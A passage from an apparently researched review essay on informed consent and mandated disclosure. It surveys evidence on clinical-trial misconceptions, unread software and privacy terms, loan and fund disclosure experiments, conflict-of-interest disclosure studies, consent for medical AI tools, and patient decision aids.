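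Questions about probability have a similar problem. A patient who says she has an 80 per cent chance of benefit may be expressing determination, or may feel that a lower number would sound like giving up. The investigator takes her answer as a forecast and records that she misjudged her chances.

This objection is convincing for survey items that ask about a study's purpose or a person's chances. It is less convincing for the woman in the borderline personality study. Her interviewer asked how her medication would be selected, a question about procedure, and then checked that she knew what "random" meant. She considered whether the study used random assignment and wrongly concluded that it did not, probably in part because of her hope.

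*Intramedullary nails versus distal locking plates for fracture of the distal femur* (2019) reports similar beliefs in interviews from a trial that randomly assigned patients with a broken thigh bone to one of two kinds of repair. When interviewers described randomisation, participants accepted it or seemed indifferent, but several still believed that they or their relative would get the most suitable operation. One said of the staff, "they decided what they thought was best". This is hard to read as optimism about the odds, because it describes staff choosing the treatment.

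The figures for individualised care are therefore probably more reliable than those that count high hopes of benefit. On the 2012 scale, the individualised care figure is about a quarter of participants instead of half, although even those items could confuse some people.

### Explaining the reasons for the design

Researchers have worried that people would refuse to join trials if someone corrected the misconception. Christopher and colleagues tested this with 154 patients who had heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression. Each patient considered a hypothetical trial for their own condition, modelled on real trials. The control group watched a narrated slideshow that resembled a standard consent disclosure. The other group watched the same slideshow after a 12-minute introduction to how trials work.

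The introduction explained that the researchers did not know which treatment was better, and would have no reason to run the trial if they did. It then explained why they assign treatments at random and cannot influence the result, why they limit doses and other medicines, and why patients and doctors don't know who is taking what. Finally, it explained that these procedures were meant to make the results valid, not to improve patients' care.

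On the ten-item scale, which runs from 10 to 50 with higher scores meaning more misconception, the control group averaged 30.9 and the group that saw the introduction averaged 24.9, a difference of six points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 10). The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the second group, but the reported six-point difference matches 24.9. Christopher and colleagues equate six points with correcting two or three of the ten answers. People with less education started with more misconceptions, and the introduction seemed to help at every level of education.

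This is a useful improvement, but plenty of misconception remains. Patients answered the questions straight after the slides, so some may have been repeating what they had just heard. The control group also spent 12 minutes less learning about trials, so the extra time may explain part of the effect.

Willingness to take part was 56 per cent in the control group and 52 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to settle the matter, since on the reported numbers the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Willing and unwilling patients had almost identical misconception scores, 27.9 and 27.8, which is better evidence against the worry about recruitment. But nobody was deciding about a real trial, and a patient with few treatments left might react differently on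 learning that the next one would be assigned at random.

*The effect of animated consent material on participants' willingness to enrol*, a 2021 protocol for a small randomised study, describes a related test of animated material about a hypothetical placebo-controlled trial of surgery. The study's main outcome is willingness to enrol, and it uses the same misconception scale. The researchers planned to question people immediately and again a week later, which would help show whether any improvement lasts.

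*Therapeutic misconceptions* warns that just adding information to consent documents is unlikely to help and may overload people. This is compatible with Christopher and colleagues' result, because their introduction explained why trials depart from ordinary care instead of adding detail about one trial. Horng and Grady suggest having someone who does not treat the patient ask for consent in some cases. That would make it easier for patients to see that the request comes from a researcher.

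The woman who hoped that her treatment was not chosen by chance could already define randomisation, so more facts about it would not have helped her much. Her mistake was to assume that the people running the study would put her needs first, as she could reasonably expect her own doctor to do. To find this mistake, a researcher has to ask the participant how she thinks her own treatment will be chosen and whom that method is meant to help.

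## Do consumers and borrowers read and use what they are told?

Patients can usually ask the doctor a question, but people who buy software or take out a loan often get only a document. The document helps them only if they notice it, read it, understand it and use it in their decision. If half the remaining people dropped out at each stage, one in sixteen would use it. Researchers have tested every stage, but seldom in the same people.

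### Noticing and reading

Almost everyone admits to skipping fine print, and *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured how often people do. It used a panel of American households that had installed a program recording every web page they opened and how long they stayed on it. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the website of at least one of 66 companies that sold or gave away software online. Shoppers could open each company's licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the software, before buying, but they did not have to.

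In 120,545 visits to software retailers, shoppers opened the licence 55 times, about once in 2,200 visits. Stricter definitions of a shopper raised the share opening it, but never above 0.17 per cent. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, though reading an average licence would take eight to ten minutes. The published version of the study, which covered 90 companies, also found one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

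Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used similar browsing records to compare licences that sellers displayed more and less prominently, and found that prominence had little effect on how many people read them. Obscure links therefore don't seem to be the main reason so few people read licences. The few who did read were just as likely to buy when the licence was one-sided.

Some economists think it doesn't matter if most buyers don't read the contract. If enough careful buyers would reject bad terms, and the seller can't tell them apart from careless ones, the seller has to offer everybody good terms. American courts have relied on this "informed minority" argument.

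Bakos and colleagues asked how large the minority of readers would have to be to make a good term worth offering. They used technical support as an example, and put its cost at roughly 20 per cent of the product's price. Suppose a company sells a $50 program to 1,000 people, and an extra copy costs it almost nothing. Giving everyone support costs $10,000. If two buyers read the licence and leave because it doesn't include support, the company loses $100. It would need to lose 200 buyers, a fifth of the total, before support paid for itself. The 20 per cent is a rough estimate based on what companies charged for support separately, but the true cost would have to be about a hundredth of that for two readers to be enough. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may still offer decent terms because they fear for their reputation.

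Making people click "I agree" doesn't make them read much either. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Seventy-four per cent chose a quick-join button that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause, which Sovern quotes, required users to give the network their first-born child. According to Fortune (2016), 98 per cent skipped past such "gotcha" clauses.

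The participants were undergraduates, and some may have noticed the clause and clicked anyway, since no court would enforce it. But Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a later version with 500 adults aged 50 and over, in which 77.6 per cent also accepted the privacy policy without opening it.

Estimates of how many people open online terms range from less than 1 per cent to roughly 20 per cent, according to figures cited by the Behavioural Insights Team, which ran six online experiments for the UK government. The length of the documents gives people a good reason not to read them. *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar, 2024) measured the terms and privacy policies of 70 digital services and found that those of 57 services would take an hour or more to read, and those of 34 at least two hours. The documents of TELUS,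 a Canadian telecoms company, ran to 123,049 words and would take 10.2 hours to read.

### Understanding

An early study cited by Bakos and colleagues found that about 14 per cent of families could accurately estimate the rate on their loans before the Truth in Lending Act made lenders state an annual percentage rate (APR), and 21 per cent could afterwards. Most borrowers still could not accurately estimate the rate that the Act was designed to make clear.

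*Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) is a study for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The researchers first interviewed 36 people in Maryland who had taken out a mortgage in the previous four months, and checked their answers against their loan papers. Many had loans that cost significantly more than they believed or contained penalties they didn't know about. Some had spent a long time comparing offers, and a few seemed to discover the terms of their own mortgage during the interview.

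The researchers then tested 819 recent mortgage customers in twelve places across the United States. Each person received forms describing two invented loans and answered questions about them. Half received the forms lenders used at the time, and half received a three-page form that the researchers had designed from scratch, with all the key costs on the first page.

| What people had to find or recognise | Wrong with the old forms | Wrong with the new form |
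|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| The amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of the two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final "balloon" payment | 30% | 30% |

On average, people answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly with the old forms and 80 per cent with the new one. The gain was 22 percentage points for complicated loans and 16 for simple ones. Customers of subprime lenders, which mostly serve people with weaker credit, scored only 2.4 points below customers of mainstream lenders on the old forms, so mainstream customers were almost as confused.

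This is strong evidence that better design can improve comprehension. It probably understates how bad the old forms were, because the researchers tested an enhanced version that included items the law didn't require, such as the interest rate. But even with the new form, which highlighted the balloon payment, nearly a third of people missed that payment and almost a quarter picked the wrong loan as cheaper. The scores show what people can get from a good form when asked to study it, with no salesperson in the room and no pile of other papers to get through.

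### Using

People may understand a disclosure and still act as they would have without it. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) had a market research firm show people one of six notices about what would happen to their answers, then ask them about risky sexual behaviour. The notices all described the same policy, but some followed every recommendation for clear writing, such as plain titles and concrete examples, while others followed few or none. A control group saw a blank screen instead.

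University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an experiment in which simplifying an alarming privacy policy had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed or what rights they thought they had. The clear version told people that the researchers would sell their data, pass it to insurers and not lock it up. "People were very pleased with our policy," said Chilton, one of the researchers. People who had seen a blank screen instead of a policy were also pleased.

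Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that privacy notices were useless, and the two researchers worried that readers would distrust a result that supported his view, so they circulated a draft before collecting the data. This makes the result more credible, but a survey presented as medical research may inspire more trust than an unfamiliar shop or app.

The article also describes an experiment by Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz in which people did seem to read closely. They saw excerpts from privacy policies about Google scanning the content of emails and Facebook using facial recognition. Some excerpts were explicit, while others were too vague to authorise the practice, according to lawyers and a judge. Many participants found the practices highly intrusive but believed they had agreed to them, whichever excerpt they read. They seem to have relied on what they expected companies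 to be allowed to do.

Better financial information did not help much in an experiment on mutual funds, which pool investors' money. American funds may now send investors a summary of two to four pages instead of a full prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) asked 186 Harvard administrative and technical staff to divide an imaginary $100,000 among four share funds, and another $100,000 among four bond funds. They paid each person 0.1 per cent of the final value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100.

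People who received the summary spent less time deciding, but they chose funds with about the same fees and past returns as people who received the full prospectus. Both groups also mishandled sales loads, the commissions investors pay when they buy or sell. A load matters much more to someone who sells after a month than to someone who holds the fund for years, yet participants with a one-month horizon chose portfolios whose charges averaged two percentage points more than necessary. Those choices would have made sense only if they expected their funds to beat the cheapest portfolio by about 24 percentage points a year.

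The mistake would have cost $2,000 on a real $100,000 investment, but it cost a participant only about $2, and some may have reasonably decided that wasn't worth an hour reading a prospectus. Still, a shorter document wasn't enough to make them notice the charges and work out their effect over one month.

Payday lenders offer small loans that borrowers repay, with a fee, on their next payday. The fee is usually $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed, so the annual percentage rate is well over 400 per cent. Lenders already had to disclose this rate, but Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, found that quite a few borrowers believed it was 15 per cent, apparently because they confused it with the $15 fee.

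Bertrand and Morse persuaded a national chain to print new information on the envelopes in which it handed out the cash. The experiment covered 1,441 borrowers at 77 stores, and chance decided which envelope each store used on a given day. Some customers got the usual envelope. The others saw one of these messages:

- The APR on a payday loan is 443 per cent, compared with 16 per cent on a credit card and 18 per cent on a car loan.
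- Borrowing $300 from a payday lender costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card.
- A simple chart shows how many times a typical borrower renews the loan before repaying it.

The dollar comparison reduced borrowing most. Over the next four months, people who received it were 5.9 percentage points, or 11 per cent, less likely to borrow in a given pay cycle than people who received the usual envelope. This implies that about 48 per cent borrowed, compared with about 54 per cent. The average amount borrowed fell by $55 per pay cycle with the dollar comparison, $38 with the APR comparison and $28 with the chart. Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly, which is encouraging because disclosure often helps educated people most.

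The researchers tracked real loans in the lender's own records, so this experiment is better evidence on whether people use disclosures than the privacy and mutual fund experiments. The effect was modest, and nearly half the informed borrowers were still borrowing. Bertrand and Morse "remain agnostic" about whether better disclosure would be enough to fix payday lending, though they point out that it costs little. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) adds that the lender did not change its behaviour during the experiment. If a law forced lenders to use these envelopes, they might redesign their products or sales talk to weaken the message.

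### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think such experiments miss the larger problem. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), they say that disclosure may be the "most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". They argue that it "does not work" and "cannot be fixed", and try to explain why lawmakers keep using it.

Part of the explanation is political. Disclosure sounds sensible because people often make bad decisions when they lack information. It also appeals to opposing sides. Those who want to protect consumers can say they have acted, those who dislike regulation can say people remain free to choose, and companies would rather disclose than face stricter rules. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, an essay by the two scholars in The Regulatory Review, notes that legislatures sometimes pass disclosure laws unanimously.

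Companies have little reason to keep disclosures short, because leaving something out may lead to a lawsuit, while an extra page that nobody reads costs almost nothing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly blame unreadable disclosures on the complexity of the subjects rather than on any intent by companies. They argue that this complexity makes it hard for lawmakers to write clear instructions and for companies to follow them.

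The most original part of their argument is about accumulation, the number of disclosures a person receives. Critics of disclosure usually complain about overload, meaning too much information in one document. A regulator can reduce overload by simplifying the document, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did when it redesigned American mortgage forms and tested them carefully. But a borrower receives at least 50 forms at the closing, the meeting where the parties sign the mortgage, and the Bureau's is only one of them. Other laws require the rest, to warn people about insurance, tax, privacy, fraud and other matters. The stack can easily exceed a hundred pages, and no single agency has the power to shrink it.

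Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture. Each new disclosure uses up a little, and the lawmaker who requires it doesn't consider how it affects all the others. A good notice can therefore fail because of unrelated notices. In their book, they imagine a person who tries to read everything in an ordinary day. In Bubb's retelling in *TMI?*, the man pauses a television commercial to read the fine print, and then breakfast becomes "a slog".

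Accumulation explains why disclosures that do well in tests might do worse in practice, and it fits Obar's measurements. Someone who used ten services with terms of typical length would need more than ten hours to read them all once. But the two scholars offer an argument about how attention works, supported by examples, and don't measure how much of Lacko and Pappalardo's 19-point gain would disappear if the borrower also received 49 other forms.

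They also overstate their conclusion. Asked what should replace disclosure, they answer that something that doesn't work needs no replacement. But the payday envelopes worked a little and cost almost nothing. The claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed" is also hard to reconcile with a form that cut errors about up-front charges from 87 to 22 per cent.

### Where disclosure has worked

The book drew a series of replies in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015). One essay, by a researcher who has studied disclosure, describes several successes. Most cities in Los Angeles County made restaurants display letter grades from hygiene inspections, and inspection results then improved dramatically. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to disclose their grades. Only 57.6 per cent of inspections there led to a grade online, and violations fell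 only slightly. Almost half the restaurants that didn't disclose a grade had earned an A, so diners couldn't assume that a missing grade was a bad one.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that simple grades invite distortion, noting that a suspiciously large share of San Diego's restaurants received an A. That could reflect lenient inspectors or cleaner kitchens. The essay reasonably argues that restaurants would not game a grade that had no effect on their business. It also acknowledges that comparing two counties at different times is difficult.

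The same essay gives examples in which the public hardly used the information at all:

- Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, published quality ratings of dialysis centres. Death rates later fell at the centres with poor ratings, although overall patient numbers did not change.
- A 1986 law required factories to report toxic pollution. Some large companies promised cuts of up to 90 per cent before they had filed their first reports.
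- When water utilities had to report contaminants, large ones reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Their customers could do very little to switch supplier.

Dialysis centres with unusually bad results in one year would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and a promise to cut pollution doesn't show that pollution fell. The water figures are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that an organisation may change because it has to measure a problem and then admit it publicly.

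Disclosure can also work through professional readers. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review defends the reports that companies must file under securities law. Ordinary shareholders may not read them, but accountants certify them, and investors and government agencies can sue over false ones. A journalist can likewise compare the emissions of a thousand factories and publish a list of the worst. Ben-Shahar and Schneider agree that such intermediaries help, but think they don't need mandated disclosure to do their work. This seems wrong for facts that only the company has, since a journalist could not compare factories that kept their emissions secret.

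However, we can't assume that intermediaries inform consumers who don't read contracts. Bakos and colleagues looked for shoppers who might have learned about software licences from consumer websites instead. In 148,552 visits, they found only three shoppers who had opened a relevant page.

The same contributor complains that Ben-Shahar and Schneider lump together disclosures the government requires, such as nutrition labels, and terms a company's lawyers write to protect it, such as most of Apple's iTunes terms. The software and NameDrop studies are mostly about terms like Apple's, so they are weaker evidence against labels and ratings than they first appear.

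A third critic in The Regulatory Review accepts that disclosure usually fails but blames the rules that let companies benefit from that failure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book describes a Ms Castellana, who drove home in a new car believing that the dealer had approved her loan. The papers made the sale conditional on finding a lender, and the dealer could back out. Ben-Shahar and Schneider saw the incomprehensible disclosure as part of the problem. The critic thinks that handing over the keys before the financing is settled is itself a trap, and that the law shouldn't allow it however clearly the papers describe it.

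### What the successes have in common

The payday envelope and hygiene grades gave people an answer they could use immediately. The envelope showed borrowers a cost that had already been calculated, and a hygiene grade gives the inspector's conclusion instead of his notes. The fund summary reported each load but left investors to work out what it would cost over a month. The summary was short and changed nobody's choice, so shortness alone doesn't explain the difference.

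Readers also need to be able to act on what they learn. A diner can walk to the next restaurant, and a payday borrower can take a smaller loan next time, but someone who dislikes a social network's privacy policy can only accept it or stay off the network, even if all her friends use it. If readers can't do much, disclosure has to change what the organisation does. The organisation must then be able to fix the problem and have some reason to fear the publicity. Water utilities could reduce contamination, and a software company could improve its licence, but the software company has little to fear because almost nobody reads or compares licences.

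It also matters who controls what is disclosed. Restaurants in Los Angeles did not grade themselves or choose whether to publish a bad result. Customers can still sue over food poisoning at a restaurant with an A grade, whereas companies often write terms to limit such claims.

Ratings succeed largely because people can use them without understanding the information they summarize. They are useful when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as a clean kitchen or a cheaper loan. They are less useful for a decision like Nadine Montgomery's, which was whether to have a caesarean section or accept a small risk of serious harm to her baby. A rating could have helped her choose a hospital, but she would still have had to decide how much each risk mattered to her.

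## Can disclosure leave people worse off?

Disclosure can lead people who read it to make worse choices, though it does little harm if nobody reads it. Much of the evidence concerns conflicts of interest, where an adviser can gain by giving advice that isn't best for the client. For example, a doctor may earn a fee for each patient she refers to a drug trial. Lawmakers and professional bodies usually require advisers to disclose such conflicts so that clients can be suitably sceptical. This works only if clients can judge how much the conflict has distorted the advice and correct for it, and if disclosing the conflict doesn't make the advice worse.

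### Advisers who exaggerate more

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who played either advisers or estimators for six rounds, with a new jar each time. A round went like this:

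1. An adviser examined the jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
2. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value.
3. The estimator earned up to $5 for an accurate guess, and nothing if the guess was more than $5 out.

In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the form said so. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these groups, estimators weren't told about the conflict. In the other, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. The jars held $18.16 on average.

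| Average per round | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

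Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. It also made estimators more sceptical. Their average guess was $3.35 below the average suggestion when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below it when it was disclosed. The extra $2.67 discount was not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, and estimators' errors grew significantly. The changes in earnings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

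With disclosure, individual guesses were further off in both directions, even though their average, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average up towards the true value. Cain therefore also measured the errors against what advisers without a conflict of interest privately thought the jars were worth. By that measure, disclosure still increased the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

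Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had received a warning, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies of both mechanisms.

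Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

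A second study, with 261 participants, replaced the coins with houses near the university, which participants could value more accurately. The same adviser and client worked together for all four rounds, so advisers had some reason to protect their reputation. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, advisers with a hidden conflict $236,137, and advisers who had to write out their conflict by hand $255,394. This time clients discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But Cain reports that disclosure affected payoffs in much the same way as it had with the coins.

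### Pressure to follow advice one doesn't trust

The students in the coin experiment never met their advisers face to face, but patients and investors often do. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) recruited 240 people at a truck parked in Pittsburgh. Each chooser could roll one of two dice for small prizes. Die A offered clearly better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in an earlier test preferred it. The chooser met an adviser, a stranger who recommended one of the dice. The chooser also saw the full list of prizes before choosing in front of the adviser.

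When advisers had nothing to gain, 7 per cent of choosers took the worse die. Other advisers could roll for a prize themselves only if the chooser took the worse die. Of the choosers they advised, 42 per cent took that die when the conflict of interest was hidden, and 76 per cent did when the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who learned of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. In a version with bigger prizes, including a $50 voucher, disclosure raised the share taking the worse die from 30 to 75 per cent.

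Perhaps these people were just being kind. By taking a slightly worse prize, a chooser let a stranger win something too. But choosers who received the disclosure were less pleased with their choice, and the pressure depended on circumstances that did not change how much the adviser stood to gain:

- When the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 77 per cent took the worse die. This fell to 60 per cent when the choosers' written instructions disclosed it instead, and to 43 per cent when the instructions added that the adviser didn't know about the disclosure.
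- In another experiment, 71 per cent took the worse die in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict. After the adviser left, they could change their minds, and the share fell to 41 per cent.
- When choosers made their only decision in private, 42 per cent took the worse die after a disclosure, compared with 12 per cent without one.

Privacy and a second chance help, but the last result shows that privacy doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Sah and colleagues recommend that someone other than the adviser disclose the conflict, and that clients decide later and somewhere else.

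A patient may not care about increasing her doctor's income, but may still worry that a refusal will look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) tested this worry in *Insinuation Anxiety*. A man offered 253 ferry passengers $5 to complete a short survey. Afterwards they could take the cash or enter a lottery that paid up to $10 and averaged $4.72. Eight per cent chose the lottery when he gave no advice, and 20 per cent did when he recommended it. When he disclosed, before recommending it, that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42 per cent did. An unrelated warning about risk had no such effect, so the extra conversation doesn't explain the increase.

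Choosing the lottery cost a passenger only 28 cents on average, so passengers gave up little money to avoid an awkward moment. The same researchers got a different result when they asked people to imagine a medical decision. In one experiment, 785 people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a procedure. When the doctor disclosed a financial interest, listeners worried more about seeming to accuse him, but their stated likelihood of following his advice fell from 3.73 to 3.14 on a five-point scale. In another medical scenario, disclosure made no significant difference to compliance. *Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that people underestimate how uncomfortable a real refusal would be. That is plausible, but people may also resist more strongly when their health is at stake. The experiments are much stronger evidence that disclosure adds pressure than that it usually makes patients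 comply.

Patients who follow a doctor's advice less after a disclosure aren't always better off, since a doctor with a financial interest may still be recommending the right test. Some people trust an adviser more after a disclosure. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, although the effect weakened when they thought carefully. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021), a randomised field experiment, warned that disclosure is not a panacea if patients are expected to correct for their doctors' possible bias.

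### A true figure that distracts

Disclosure can harm people even when no adviser pressures them. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. A lender often pays a broker more if the borrower accepts an interest rate above the standard one. The broker can use this money to reduce the borrower's up-front costs, or keep it without telling the borrower. The proposal addressed a real problem. Woodward and Hall, who studied brokers' charges, found that borrowers who paid their broker in cash as well as through a lender's commission paid twice as much as similar borrowers who paid no cash.

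*The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004), an FTC study, tested the proposed rule. Just over 500 recent mortgage customers saw the costs of two invented loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, without being told which was which. In three of the five groups, the broker's loan also carried a disclosure of what the lender paid the broker. The direct lender's loan never did, because the rule would have covered only brokers. Each person compared the loans twice, once when the broker's loan was cheaper and once when both cost the same.

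| Result | No disclosure (two groups) | Original proposal | Revised form | FTC staff's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85% and 94% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Saw that equal loans cost the same | 95% and 99% | 49% | 53% | 57% |

The extra figure was accurate, and people could still see the total costs. They may have counted the lender's payment as an additional charge, or assumed that a loan with a commission must be a bad deal. When the loans cost the same, about 60 per cent of people in the disclosure groups still picked one over the other, and 75 to 90 per cent of those people picked the direct lender's loan.

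FTC staff were not neutral, since they had already warned that the disclosure might confuse borrowers. But the wording they drafted did no better than the department's, so bad wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. A more serious limitation is that Lacko and Pappalardo shortened the forms so that people would notice the disclosure. Borrowers with a full stack of mortgage papers would often miss it and so avoid the confusion. The experiment also provides little evidence about a rule covering both brokers and lenders, which might have caused less bias.

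The broker disclosure gave borrowers a figure about the broker's incentives, which they could not easily use to judge which loan was cheaper. Lacko and Pappalardo's later form gave clearer cost figures.

### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

Undergraduates who play advisers for an hour have no professional reputation or code of ethics to think about. In Sah (2019), *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, disclosure reduced bias in some settings and increased it in others. Sah argues that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of what people in their position are supposed to do. Advisers who believe that clients come first then give less biased advice, while those who believe that everyone looks after themselves give more biased advice. This seems a good reason not to assume that doctors would behave like the students with the coins.

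Sah and her colleagues also cite experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when clients could punish advisers, or when the same pair dealt with each other repeatedly. But in the house-price study, which also involved repeated dealings, advisers exaggerated in every round. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments with encouraging results make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe her advice, and reminding her to put patients first may then not help much, because she thinks she already does.

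Laws that publicise drug companies' payments to doctors have had mixed results, according to research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). After a disclosure law in Massachusetts, prescriptions for several kinds of drug fell for both branded and generic versions, so it isn't obvious that patients benefited. A federal law barely changed the average payment, but companies then paid more money to fewer doctors.

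### Who is responsible after the signature?

Disclosure may make advisers feel less responsible for the advice they give, an effect called moral licensing. The first dice experiment gives limited evidence for this. Advisers whose choosers had taken the worse die could then pick either die for themselves. The better die was picked by 62 per cent of those who had disclosed their conflict of interest and 33 per cent of those who had hidden it. Those who hid it may have been trying to believe their own advice. Advisers who disclosed also rated their advice as more honest, although they recommended the worse die at least as often. In the version with bigger prizes, the difference in which die advisers picked was smaller and not statistically significant.

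Consent can shift responsibility more formally. A patient who agrees to an operation knowing that it carries a 1 per cent risk of paralysis accepts that risk. This is fair if the surgeon has done everything he should, because only the patient can say whether relief from pain is worth the remaining danger. It is much less fair if the risk comes from equipment that the hospital should have tested.

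*Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) applies this distinction to medical AI. They note that consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise be unethical or illegal, and worry that hospitals will use it to excuse poorly tested tools. Suppose a hospital tells a patient that its scan-reading software may be unreliable, and she signs a consent form. If the software misses a tumour, the hospital can point to her signature, even though it could have tested the software and she could not. Patients also often sign such forms on arrival, when their only alternative is to seek care elsewhere.

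The legal scholar Cohen, whom Spector-Bagdady and London cite, thinks the legal duty to disclose AI use is probably strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe the tool's recommendation. They agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this. But they argue that asking for consent doesn't make it acceptable to use a tool that the doctor has credible reason to think is faulty. The hospital should first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask which uses need the patient's consent.

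Their first example is a mental health chatbot that asks patients screening questions before they see a therapist. Patients can choose whether to answer, so asking for their consent makes sense. The second is an automated alert that identifies patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert is part of how the hospital runs, and neither patients nor doctors can usually opt out of it. Telling patients about it does not lower the standard of accuracy it has to meet.

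This is a moral argument, and the editorial gives no example of a hospital that has used consent in this way. The argument also doesn't justify secrecy. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may see secrecy as disrespectful, paternalistic or self-interested. Mello and colleagues, whose proposal the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises, would decide what to tell patients based on how much physical harm a tool could cause and how far patients could act on the information. Mello and colleagues want hospitals to be open about using a tool and to give patients a part in governing it, even when patients don't need to hear about it during their care.

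## What improves lay understanding, and by how much?

A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website for someone choosing between medical options. At a minimum, it states the decision, describes the likely benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out which of these matter most to them. An aid for Nadine Montgomery would have compared a caesarean section with a vaginal birth, given the chances of harm to her and her baby from each, and asked how much each harm worried her. Aids are meant to supplement a conversation with the doctor.

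Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, first published its review of patient decision aids in 2003. The latest edition, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* (2024), combines 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 adults, from searches up to March 2022. Each trial compared an aid with usual care, and together they covered 71 decisions, such as whether to take statins or have prostate cancer screening.

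| Outcome | Effect of the aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 |
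| Feeling unsure of one's own values | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |

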